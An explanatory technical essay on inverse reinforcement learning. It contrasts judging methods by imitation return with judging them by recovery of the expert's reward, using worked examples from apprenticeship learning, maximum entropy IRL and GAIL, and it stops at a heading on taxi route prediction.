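# Imitation performance and reward recovery as criteria of success in inverse reinforcement learning

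## Two things inverse reinforcement learning can be asked for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour that is good, or nearly good, by the standard of that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the learner can get into, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an expert performs the task, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

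Inverse reinforcement learning exists largely because rewards are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their example. A driver trades off things such as following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. They concede in a footnote that one can say in English what a driver maximises ("personal happiness"), but the practical problem is expressing that as a function of the states of the road. Engineers often end up adjusting a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, which is much harder than demonstrating the task.

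Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two criteria of success. A method meets the imitation criterion if the behaviour it learns matches the expert's, or earns as much under the expert's own reward. It meets the reward-recovery criterion if the reward it learns equals the expert's, up to differences that do not matter for the intended use. A method can meet the imitation criterion and miss the reward-recovery criterion by a wide margin. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the user wants the behaviour or the reward, and the field has had both kinds of user from the start.

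### A decision problem and a noisy expert

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) rates the Markov decision process (MDP) as by far the most popular model of the expert's task in IRL. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. On the highway, a state might record the car's lane and speed and the positions of the cars around it, the actions would include braking and changing lane, and the transition probabilities would have to account for what the other drivers do.

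A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

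About the smallest MDP with a choice in it looks like this. There is one start state. Action a leads to state X, action b leads to state Y, and the episode ends. The reward is 1 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y. With only one step, discounting plays no part. This is the true reward, meaning the reward function that generated the expert's behaviour: the experimenter knows it and the algorithm does not. (Outside such experiments nobody knows it, and with human experts it is a further question whether anything of the kind exists.)

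An optimal expert would choose a every time. Real experts are less tidy. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with real driving and navigation data, which they called "inherently noisy and imperfect", and built a probabilistic model to cope with it. Its descendant, maximum causal entropy IRL, is the most popular formulation according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The expert in these models is soft-optimal: it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's long-run value. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, that is, the return from taking a now and carrying on from there. Then

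probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number τ is the temperature. Near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action; at very high temperatures it picks at random. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, use the same formula with β in place of 1/τ. Versions differ over whether "carrying on from there" means perfect play or play with the same noise, but in a one-step problem there is nothing to carry on with.

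In the example, the long-run values equal the rewards, 1 for a and 0 for b. At temperature 1, the expert therefore chooses a with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or 73.1%, and b with probability 26.9%.

The noise makes the expert more realistic and also provides information about the strength of its preferences. A perfectly optimal expert would choose X over Y whether X were much better or only slightly better, so its choices would carry no information about the size of the gap. A soft-optimal expert errs less often as the gap grows, so if the temperature is known, its error rate is evidence of how much it prefers X to Y, as well as which one it prefers.

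### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Demonstrations are recordings of the expert at work, usually as trajectories, which are sequences of alternating states and actions. There are two broad ways to use them.

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It neither uses nor learns a reward. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the canonical approach to imitation learning and IRL as the alternative that learns a reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) distinguishes asking how an expert solves a task from asking why the expert behaves that way.

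Given enough demonstrations from the two-action expert, behavioural cloning would learn the policy "choose a 73.1% of the time". This policy completely and correctly describes what the expert does in the start state, but it does not refer to X or Y. If the environment changed so that a led to Y, the cloned policy would still choose a at the same rate.

IRL starts from the same recordings, usually together with knowledge of the transition probabilities, and produces a reward function. To get behaviour from the reward function, one has to run a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm on it, which can take a lot of computation but can be repeated in another environment. Re-optimisation means training a new policy from scratch on a fixed learned reward, and it is the main thing a reward permits that a cloned policy does not.

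### Where the two aims came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They named two uses for it: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", such as an animal or a person.

When IRL is used to study a natural system, the aim is to find the reward itself. Arora and Doshi trace this motive to Russell's earlier introduction of IRL, which suggested it as a source of computational models of human and animal behaviour, since such models are difficult to specify by hand. Biomechanics already had examples of what such a reward might look like, including the minimum-jerk principle mentioned by Abbeel and Ng, which explains primates' limb movements by supposing that they are as smooth as possible. A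 scientist who proposes such a principle is making a claim about the purpose of the movement and doesn't need to reproduce it in a robot. A model that reproduced every movement from the wrong objective would still be wrong about that purpose.

Ng and Russell also had a practical reason for wanting the reward. They wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Swamy and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*). Arora and Doshi explain why the reward transfers better than a policy. Even a small change to the environment, such as in how noisy the effects of actions are, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, and if the new environment has extra states, it may only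 need to be extended to cover them.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng repeated the line about transferability as their reason for learning a reward, but their goal, which they called apprenticeship learning, was only to find a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. They proved that their algorithm finds such a policy even though it may never recover that reward. In each round, the algorithm searches for a reward on which the expert beats every policy found so far, computes the best policy for that reward, and adds that policy to a list. It outputs the list and uses the rewards only to generate the policies.

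The justification in that paper therefore relies on a property of the true reward, while the guarantee covers only the policy. The two are compatible, because a reward can be a useful intermediate step without being correct. But the guarantee doesn't cover the reward, so the success of apprenticeship learning is not evidence that IRL delivers the transferable task definition that Ng and Russell had in mind.

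In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) explicitly distinguish apprenticeship learning from situations in which "knowledge of the rewards is a goal by itself", such as eliciting somebody's preferences, and give separate solutions for the two tasks. Swamy and colleagues observe that economists and cognitive scientists often want to analyse the recovered reward, whereas machine learning researchers more commonly use IRL to imitate an expert or predict what the expert will do.

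Forecasting belongs with imitation here because a forecast is also judged against behaviour, even when nobody intends to copy that behaviour. Arora and Doshi's recurring example is a self-driving car that has to merge into a lane of traffic. The car needs a model of the driver already in the lane to predict whether she will brake, but its task is different from hers and it would not follow her policy itself.

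### What each product is good for

MacGlashan and Littman ran a small experiment that clearly shows the difference between a learned policy and a learned reward. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a 30-by-30 grid. The reward is 1 in blue cells, −10 in red, green and purple cells, and 0 elsewhere. The expert supplied four trajectories. For imitation, MacGlashan and Littman trained a decision tree to map states to actions. For IRL, they fitted a reward to the same trajectories, with one weight for each cell colour, and used a planner that looked 45 steps ahead. They tested both methods from two start positions absent from the demonstrations, and from a demonstrated start position with the blue goal cell moved.

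| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | Goal moved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (imitation) | 1 obstacle hit | 4 obstacles hit | never reached goal | 0.27 s |
| Learned reward, planning 45 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

The decision tree had learned where the expert went, which was no longer useful when the goal moved. The planner had a reward for standing on blue and penalties for certain other colours, so it could compute a route the expert had never taken.

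Three test cases on one grid are weak evidence for any general claim, and the set-up favours IRL. The expert's reward and the rewards the learner could choose from all depended only on the colour of the cell, so the learner could represent the true reward and few wrong ones. A learner with a wider choice of rewards can go wrong in more ways.

Training time matters too. A cloned policy takes little computation to fit or run, and MacGlashan and Littman point out that a designer may prefer it because planning on the true task takes too much. Swamy and colleagues argue more strongly that the usual IRL loop turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into repeatedly solving the hard problem of reinforcement learning. Someone who will use the behaviour only in the environment where the expert demonstrated it does this extra computation to learn a reward they then discard. They may still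 have reason to do so, since planning can provide behaviour for states that the demonstrations missed.

Anyone who wants to move the behaviour to a new environment, or to learn what the expert was trying to achieve, needs the reward itself, and needs it to be right in the respects that matter. The argument that rewards transfer is about the true reward, and a learned reward has this advantage only to the extent that it resembles the true one. Ng and Russell had already found that a large set of rewards fits any given policy.

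### Five candidate rewards

Suppose five IRL algorithms take the two-action expert's demonstrations as input and produce five different rewards.

| Candidate | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| True | 1 for reaching X, 0 for reaching Y |
| Large | 10 for reaching X, 0 for reaching Y |
| Small | 0.01 for reaching X, 0 for reaching Y |
| Reversed | −0.01 for reaching X, 0 for reaching Y |
| Action-based | 1 for taking a, 0 for taking b, whatever follows |

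The later sections score all five by each measure. "Large" and "small" get the direction of the preference right but its strength wrong, which should matter for a soft-optimal agent but not for an optimal one. "Reversed" is numerically almost the same as "small", but it favours Y.

Unlike the others, an "action-based" reward values the move itself and not where it leads. A colleague who usually turns left out of the lift may want the coffee machine down the left-hand corridor, or she may just like turning left. As long as the machine stays where it is, both explanations give her the same reward every morning. MacGlashan and Littman included a version of their learner with a planning horizon of zero, whose reward could only encode which action to prefer in each state. They classed it as imitation learning, and it failed to reach the goal in each of their three grid tests.

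## Judging the learned policy by its return under the true reward

Experimenters usually test an IRL method by running the policy it produces, adding up the true reward the policy collects, and comparing the total with the expert's. They don't evaluate the learned reward itself. Because the true reward must be known, most such tests take place in simulations, where the "expert" is often a policy trained on a known reward.

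Write J(π) for the return of a policy π under the true reward. The simplest score is the ratio J(π)/J(expert), which Abbeel and Ng plotted in their experiments. Its weakness is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In the two-action example the expert earns 0.731 and a coin toss earns 0.5, or 68% of the expert's return. Adding 10 to the reward for both X and Y changes nothing about which action is better, but it raises the coin toss to 98%. A common remedy is to rescale between a random policy and the expert:

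normalised return = (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random))

On the normalized scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, regardless of any constant added to the returns. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) reports its results on this scale.

Both scores can exceed 1. Because the two-action expert is noisy, the policy "always a" has a higher return than the expert, with a return of 1 and a normalised return of 2.16. It is better than the expert's policy under the expert's own reward, even though it is a worse copy of the expert.

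### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng proved that their apprenticeship algorithm does well on this test. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s)

Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates, for example, whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The designer supplies the features. The weights w* are unknown, except that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

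The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of these features along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear, the return of π is w*·μ(π). The k numbers in μ(π) therefore determine the policy's return under every reward of this form.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

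|J(π) − J(expert)| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. The argument works for every admissible w*, so the learner doesn't have to find out which one is the expert's.

In full, the loop that finds such a policy is:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
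2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise the margin by which the expert outscores every policy found so far.
3. If the margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing this algorithm with a related proposal, therefore describes the "reward" as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. Step 4 then looks for a policy that the classifier would place on the expert's side.

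Once the loop stops, a person can inspect the listed policies and pick one, or the algorithm can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode. It chooses the probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

The two-action example shows how little the rewards in this loop have to resemble the true one. If the features are "reached X" and "reached Y", the expert's feature expectations are (0.731, 0.269). The starting policy, "always a", has feature expectations of (1, 0). Unlike this policy, the expert sometimes reaches Y, so step 2 gives weights of about (−0.71, 0.71), a reward that favours Y. The best policy for that reward is "always b", with feature expectations of (0, 1). No weights make the expert beat both policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. A mixture of 73.1% "always a" and 26.9% "always b" matches the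 expert's feature expectations exactly and earns 0.731.

The normalised return is a perfect 1, even though the only reward the algorithm optimised reversed the expert's preference. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows both to happen together.

The guarantee depends on the features. If the true reward includes something the features don't capture, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the missing part.

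### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on 128-by-128 grids. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward. The learner had one feature per region, marking whether the agent was in it. The expert followed the optimal policy.

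The experiment compared the algorithm with three baselines. "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert and moves at random elsewhere. The other two record how often the expert took each action within a region, then either sample from those frequencies or always take the most common action. The score was the learned policy's return divided by the expert's, averaged over 20 grids, with up to 100,000 demonstrated trajectories.

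The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's return after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The regional baselines did better than direct mimicry at first, but they never reached the expert's level because one rule per region is too coarse to express the optimal policy.

This result was much better than the theory guaranteed. With 64 features and their discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the number of demonstrations comes to about ten million to be within 1% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. The bound gives a sufficient number, and evidently far fewer are enough.

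The comparison with mimicry is uneven, though. The mimic could learn what to do in a cell only from seeing the expert there, and there were 16,384 cells. The apprenticeship algorithm had only 64 weights to consider, and it had a planner and the exact transition probabilities. When Abbeel and Ng also gave it the regions with non-zero rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of inferring a reward from that of knowing the dynamics and the right features.

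In their other experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Nobody had written down a reward for these styles, so there was no return to compute. Abbeel and Ng compared feature expectations instead, and judged by eye that the algorithm had learned every style. For the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. The middle-lane feature differed more, at 0.467 and 0.320 respectively. Anyone who learns from human experts faces the same difficulty, because computing the return requires the reward that IRL is meant to supply.

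### Doing better than the expert

In 2007 Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, an apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert, and "also almost as badly".

Their alternative requires the designer to know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1, and the problem becomes a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights:

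v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The apprentice maximizes its advantage over the expert under the least favorable reward weights. Copying the expert guarantees an advantage of zero, so v*, the value of this game, is never negative. Syed and Schapire solved the game by repeatedly computing the best policy for the current weights, then shifting weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The mixture of these policies earns at least the expert's return plus v*, minus a small error. Their algorithm also takes fewer rounds than Abbeel and Ng's when there are many features.

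In the two-action example, suppose the designer supplies the single feature "reached X" and knows that it is good. The best policy is "always a", and v* is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If the designer supplies both "reached X" and "reached Y" as good features, any gain on one is a loss on the other, so v* falls to zero and the apprentice copies the expert.

Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator whose features marked high speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad:

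| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, from fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

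The game method produces better driving by any ordinary standard, but the designer supplied that standard. The bad expert was trying to hit cars and leave the road. "True reward" here means the reward that produced the expert's driving, and under that reward a policy with no collisions is a failure. The method also got the same figures with the bad expert as with no expert, so a high return can come from what the designer already knew, and the method's good driving is no evidence that it learned anything from those demonstrations.

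### Matching every state and action

Researchers were already evaluating many IRL algorithms by the policies they produced. With imitation as the goal, Ho and Ermon asked "why, then, must we learn a cost function" (a cost is a negative reward) if doing so takes a lot of computation and still doesn't specify which actions to take.

Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces feature expectations with the occupancy measure. This is the discounted frequency ρ(s, a) with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. The return under any reward r on states and actions is then

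J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the same frequencies, and if every state-action pair has a feature of its own, the two are identical. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the expert's return under every such reward, with no assumption that the designer chose the right features.

Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore match the occupancy measure directly and skip the intermediate step of recovering a reward.

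Matching the expert's state-action distribution exactly isn't practical with a finite set of demonstrations, since the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of the difference between the learner's distribution and the expert's, with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the same objective for GAIL ten years later.

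The algorithm alternates between two updates. It runs the current policy and trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. Then it updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. As *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) sets out, the best possible discriminator gives each pair the value

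D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π are the frequencies of that pair under the expert and the learner, and the learner's reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)). One can work this out for the two-action expert at three moments in training:

| Learner's chance of choosing a | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 73.1% (same as expert) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
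| 90% | 0.59 | 1.31 |

The reward favours whichever action, a or b, the learner chooses less often than the expert does, even though the expert's preference for X hasn't changed. This pushes the learner towards the expert's behaviour. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ and the reward is the same for both actions, so training a new policy on that reward would not favour either one. GAIL has succeeded at that point, although the discriminator contains no information about the task. Later experiments confirmed that such rewards work poorly for training in a changed environment.

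Syed and Schapire's complaint also applies to GAIL. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that if the demonstrations are not optimal, the policy GAIL learns won't be either.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They trained each expert on the task's known cost function and gave the learners small sets of demonstrations. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement. Two methods based on linear features, including a version of Abbeel and Ng's, did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant", which shows how badly feature matching can do when the features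 are wrong for the task.

Small errors compound in behavioural cloning because a slightly wrong action leads to a state a little outside the demonstrations, where the next action is likely to be worse. GAIL trains by acting in the environment, so it gets a signal when its policy drifts from the demonstrations. This training took about as many samples as training the expert from the true cost function.

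### How recent work reports performance

Return is still the standard measure. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state their results as bounds on the "imitation gap", J(expert) − J(π). They ran their method and six others on eight simulated control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning, and plotted return against the number of interactions with the environment. Their method approached the expert's return as fast as the earlier methods or faster. Much of the competition in this line of work is now over how few interactions a learner needs to reach a given return.

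Xu and colleagues do use a learned reward. They first clone the expert, then start adversarial training with the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the reward. In the two-action example, this reward would be −0.31 for a and −1.31 for b. But they argue that the learner doesn't need the original reward, as long as its reward gives the same differences in return between policies. Even their "reward error" compares returns. It measures how much the expert's advantage over the starting policy differs between the initial reward and the true reward.

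A reward can be much cruder than this and still score well. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, took standard datasets of recorded behaviour, deleted the rewards, and kept one high-scoring trajectory as the demonstration. They then labelled every state with a reward based only on how close it was to the nearest state in that trajectory, and trained policies on the relabelled data with two reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC. The table gives total normalised scores, on which an expert earns roughly 100 per dataset:

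| Reward used in training | Maze navigation, IQL (6 datasets) | Locomotion, IQL (9 datasets) | Locomotion, ReBRAC (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 390 | 709 | 796 |
| Closeness to one demonstration | 404 | 679 | 758 |
| None (behavioural cloning) | 103 | 454 | 454 |

Rewarding closeness to a single trajectory did slightly better than using the true reward in the mazes and a little worse on locomotion. The locomotion shortfall was larger with ReBRAC, which achieved higher returns when trained on the true reward. Dong and colleagues suspect that earlier claims to match or beat the true reward depended largely on the choice of learner, since the same reward can look as good as the true one with a weak optimiser and fall behind with a better one.

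In their experiments on robot manipulation, where the learner had to explore for itself, the closeness reward produced no successes on any of nine tasks. A version that compared each state with the matching stage of the demonstration succeeded 49% of the time on average, while training on the true reward succeeded only 21% of the time. The true reward is correct by definition, but here it was sparse, so a learner that rarely or never succeeded had little to learn from. Return therefore depends on how easy a reward is to optimise as well as on whether it is correct, and in these tests ease of optimisation mattered more.

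### The case for stopping at return

None of this matters to someone who only wants the behaviour. Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to pick parts off a conveyor belt at the speed and position an operator demonstrated. The factory benefits from the parts picked, and return measures that benefit if the true reward captures what the factory cares about. A correct reward function that led to a clumsier arm would be less useful to the factory than an incorrect one that led to a good arm.

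Return also captures consequences that one-step prediction error can miss. A humanoid that copies nearly every action correctly and then falls over has failed, and its return reflects the fall. The matching results also mean that the factory doesn't have to know its own reward. If the arm reproduces the operator's occupancy measure, it gets the same return as the operator under any weighting of speed, breakages and motor wear that depends on the arm's states and actions. It would be odd to require the algorithm to identify the weighting too, when the arm and the operator get the same return under every candidate.

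I think this argument is sound, but only for a fixed environment. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures for a single environment. An occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities, so if the belt speeds up, the same policy produces different frequencies and equal return is no longer guaranteed.

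### A perfect score without a reward

Behavioural cloning reproduces the two-action expert's choices, so it earns 0.731 and has a normalised return of 1, with no reward in it anywhere.

The five candidate rewards can go through the same test once something turns each of them into a policy. The table uses the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1, the same model that generated the expert:

| Source of the policy | Chance of a | Return | Normalised return |
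|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 73.1% | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| Large | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 2.16 |
| Small | 50.2% | 0.502 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 49.8% | 0.498 | −0.01 |
| Action-based | 73.1% | 0.731 | 1.00 |

"Large" gets the strength of the preference wrong by a factor of ten and has the best score, because exaggerating the preference removes the expert's mistakes. "Small" and "reversed" disagree about which outcome is better and come out almost level, since both preferences are too weak to have much effect at this temperature. (A planner that always took the best action would separate them completely.)

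The action-based reward leads to the same return as the true one, although it assigns no value to reaching X. Behavioural cloning also gets this return, and running more episodes wouldn't separate the three, because they all produce the same policy.

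## Judging the learned model by how well it predicts new demonstrations

Computing a return requires the true reward, which nobody has for a taxi driver. Records of the driver's trips are easier to get, so an experimenter can fit a reward to some of the trips and check how well the fitted model predicts the rest.

Held-out likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations kept back. Researchers usually report it as an average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

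NLL = −(1/N) Σ log P(ζᵢ)

where ζ₁ to ζ_N are the held-out trajectories. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that gave every trajectory probability 1 would score 0, and one that gave each of them probability ½ would score 0.693. Keeping some demonstrations back matters because a flexible model can fit accidents of its training trips that don't recur.

Coarser scores use only the model's best guess. Action accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's most likely action is the one the expert took. For routes, the equivalent is the share of trips whose predicted route matches the driver's, or the share of the distance the two routes have in common.

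### The likelihood of one demonstration

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the start state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. The start and transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so comparing rewards requires only the action probabilities.

For a soft-optimal policy these take a simple form. Define the soft value of a state as

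V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over the available actions and τ is the temperature. The formula for the soft-optimal policy then becomes exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions is

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]/τ,

summed over the steps t of the demonstration. V(s) is a smoothed version of the best available Q, and always a little above it. Each term therefore measures how far the expert's action fell short, according to the candidate reward, of what the state had to offer.

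In the two-action example at temperature 1, V = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. Choosing a contributes 1 − 1.313 = −0.313 to the log-likelihood, and choosing b contributes −1.313. The expert chooses a 73.1% of the time, so the true reward has an expected NLL of 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582 nats. No model can have a lower expected NLL, because the expert's choices are random.

### Confidence counts for more than direction

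The table shows scores for the five candidate rewards, computed using the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 as before. The last column is the squared difference between the predicted and actual action probabilities, summed over the two actions.

| Source of the prediction | Expected NLL (nats) | Best guess correct | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.582 | 73.1% | 0 |
| True reward | 0.582 | 73.1% | 0 |
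| Large | 2.69 | 73.1% | 0.145 |
| Small | 0.691 | 73.1% | 0.104 |
| Reversed | 0.695 | 26.9% | 0.109 |
| Action-based | 0.582 | 73.1% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% | 0.107 |

"Reversed" predicts the demonstrations far better than "large", even though only "large" prefers the right action. "Large" gives action b a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but the expert takes b more than a quarter of the time, and each occurrence lowers the log-likelihood by ten nats. "Reversed" prefers the wrong action so weakly that it predicts only slightly worse than a coin flip. Of the five rewards, "large" had the highest return but has the worst likelihood. The other four rank in the same order on both measures.

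"Small" and "reversed" differ by less than 0.005 nats, but the difference is consistent. "Small" scores better on any test set in which a is the more common action, which would happen about 99% of the time with 25 demonstrations.

Squared error is less severe, because the penalty for any single surprising action is bounded. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, build an IRL algorithm on it. They adjust a reward until the resulting policy's action probabilities match the expert's observed frequencies as closely as possible, giving more weight to states the expert visited more often. "Large" still scores worse than "reversed" on this measure, but by much less.

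"Large" scores badly partly because of the assumed noise. Likelihood depends on the reward only through Q/τ, so multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. The true reward also gets 2.69 when scored at temperature 0.1, and "large" gets the best possible score, 0.582, at temperature 10. Fitting the temperature on a few demonstrations before comparing rewards would correct the scores of both "large" and "small", but "reversed" would do no better than a coin toss at any temperature.

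If the temperature is a free parameter, the demonstrations can't distinguish an expert with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Fixing the temperature removes this ambiguity by assuming how carefully people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, it causes an error in the learned reward.

### Maximum entropy IRL

So far, likelihood has been used to score rewards after they are learned. Maximum entropy IRL instead uses it as the learning objective, searching for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

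Ziebart and colleagues reached this method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by way of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Many different distributions over paths have the same feature expectations as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to pick one. Ziebart and colleagues picked the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the matching condition allows. For an environment without randomness it is

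P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ)/Z(θ).

Here f_ζ is the vector of feature counts along the path ζ, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

This model again describes the soft-optimal expert. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, Q(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t plus V(s_{t+1}). When Q − V is summed over a path, the V(s_{t+1}) in each Q cancels the V(s_{t+1}) subtracted at the next step. At temperature 1, the sum is therefore the total reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) equals log Z(θ).

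To find the best weights, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Work backwards from the destination to compute Z for every state, and from it the probability of each action.
2. Work forwards from the start to compute how often the model expects to visit each state.
3. Compare the expected feature counts with those in the demonstrations.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the expert collects more often than the model does, lower the others, and go back to step 1.

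The difference in step 3 is exactly the gradient of the log-likelihood. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about return also holds. In a deterministic environment, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. For random transitions, the 2008 method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on the expert's behaviour.

Suppose the two-action expert chooses a in 73 of 100 demonstrations and the features are "reached X" and "reached Y". Maximum entropy IRL sets the difference between the feature weights to log(73/27) = 0.995, close to the true difference of 1. It recovers the reward clearly better than Abbeel and Ng's loop, which matched the same expert by optimising a reward that favoured Y. But this result depends on the experimenter supplying the right temperature and features that describe outcomes. If "took a" were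 the only feature, the method would assign the same 0.995 to the action.

The inventors' extended abstract, also called *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claims that their method achieves nearly the expert's return "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable", but doesn't promise to recover the reward.

### Predicting taxi routes

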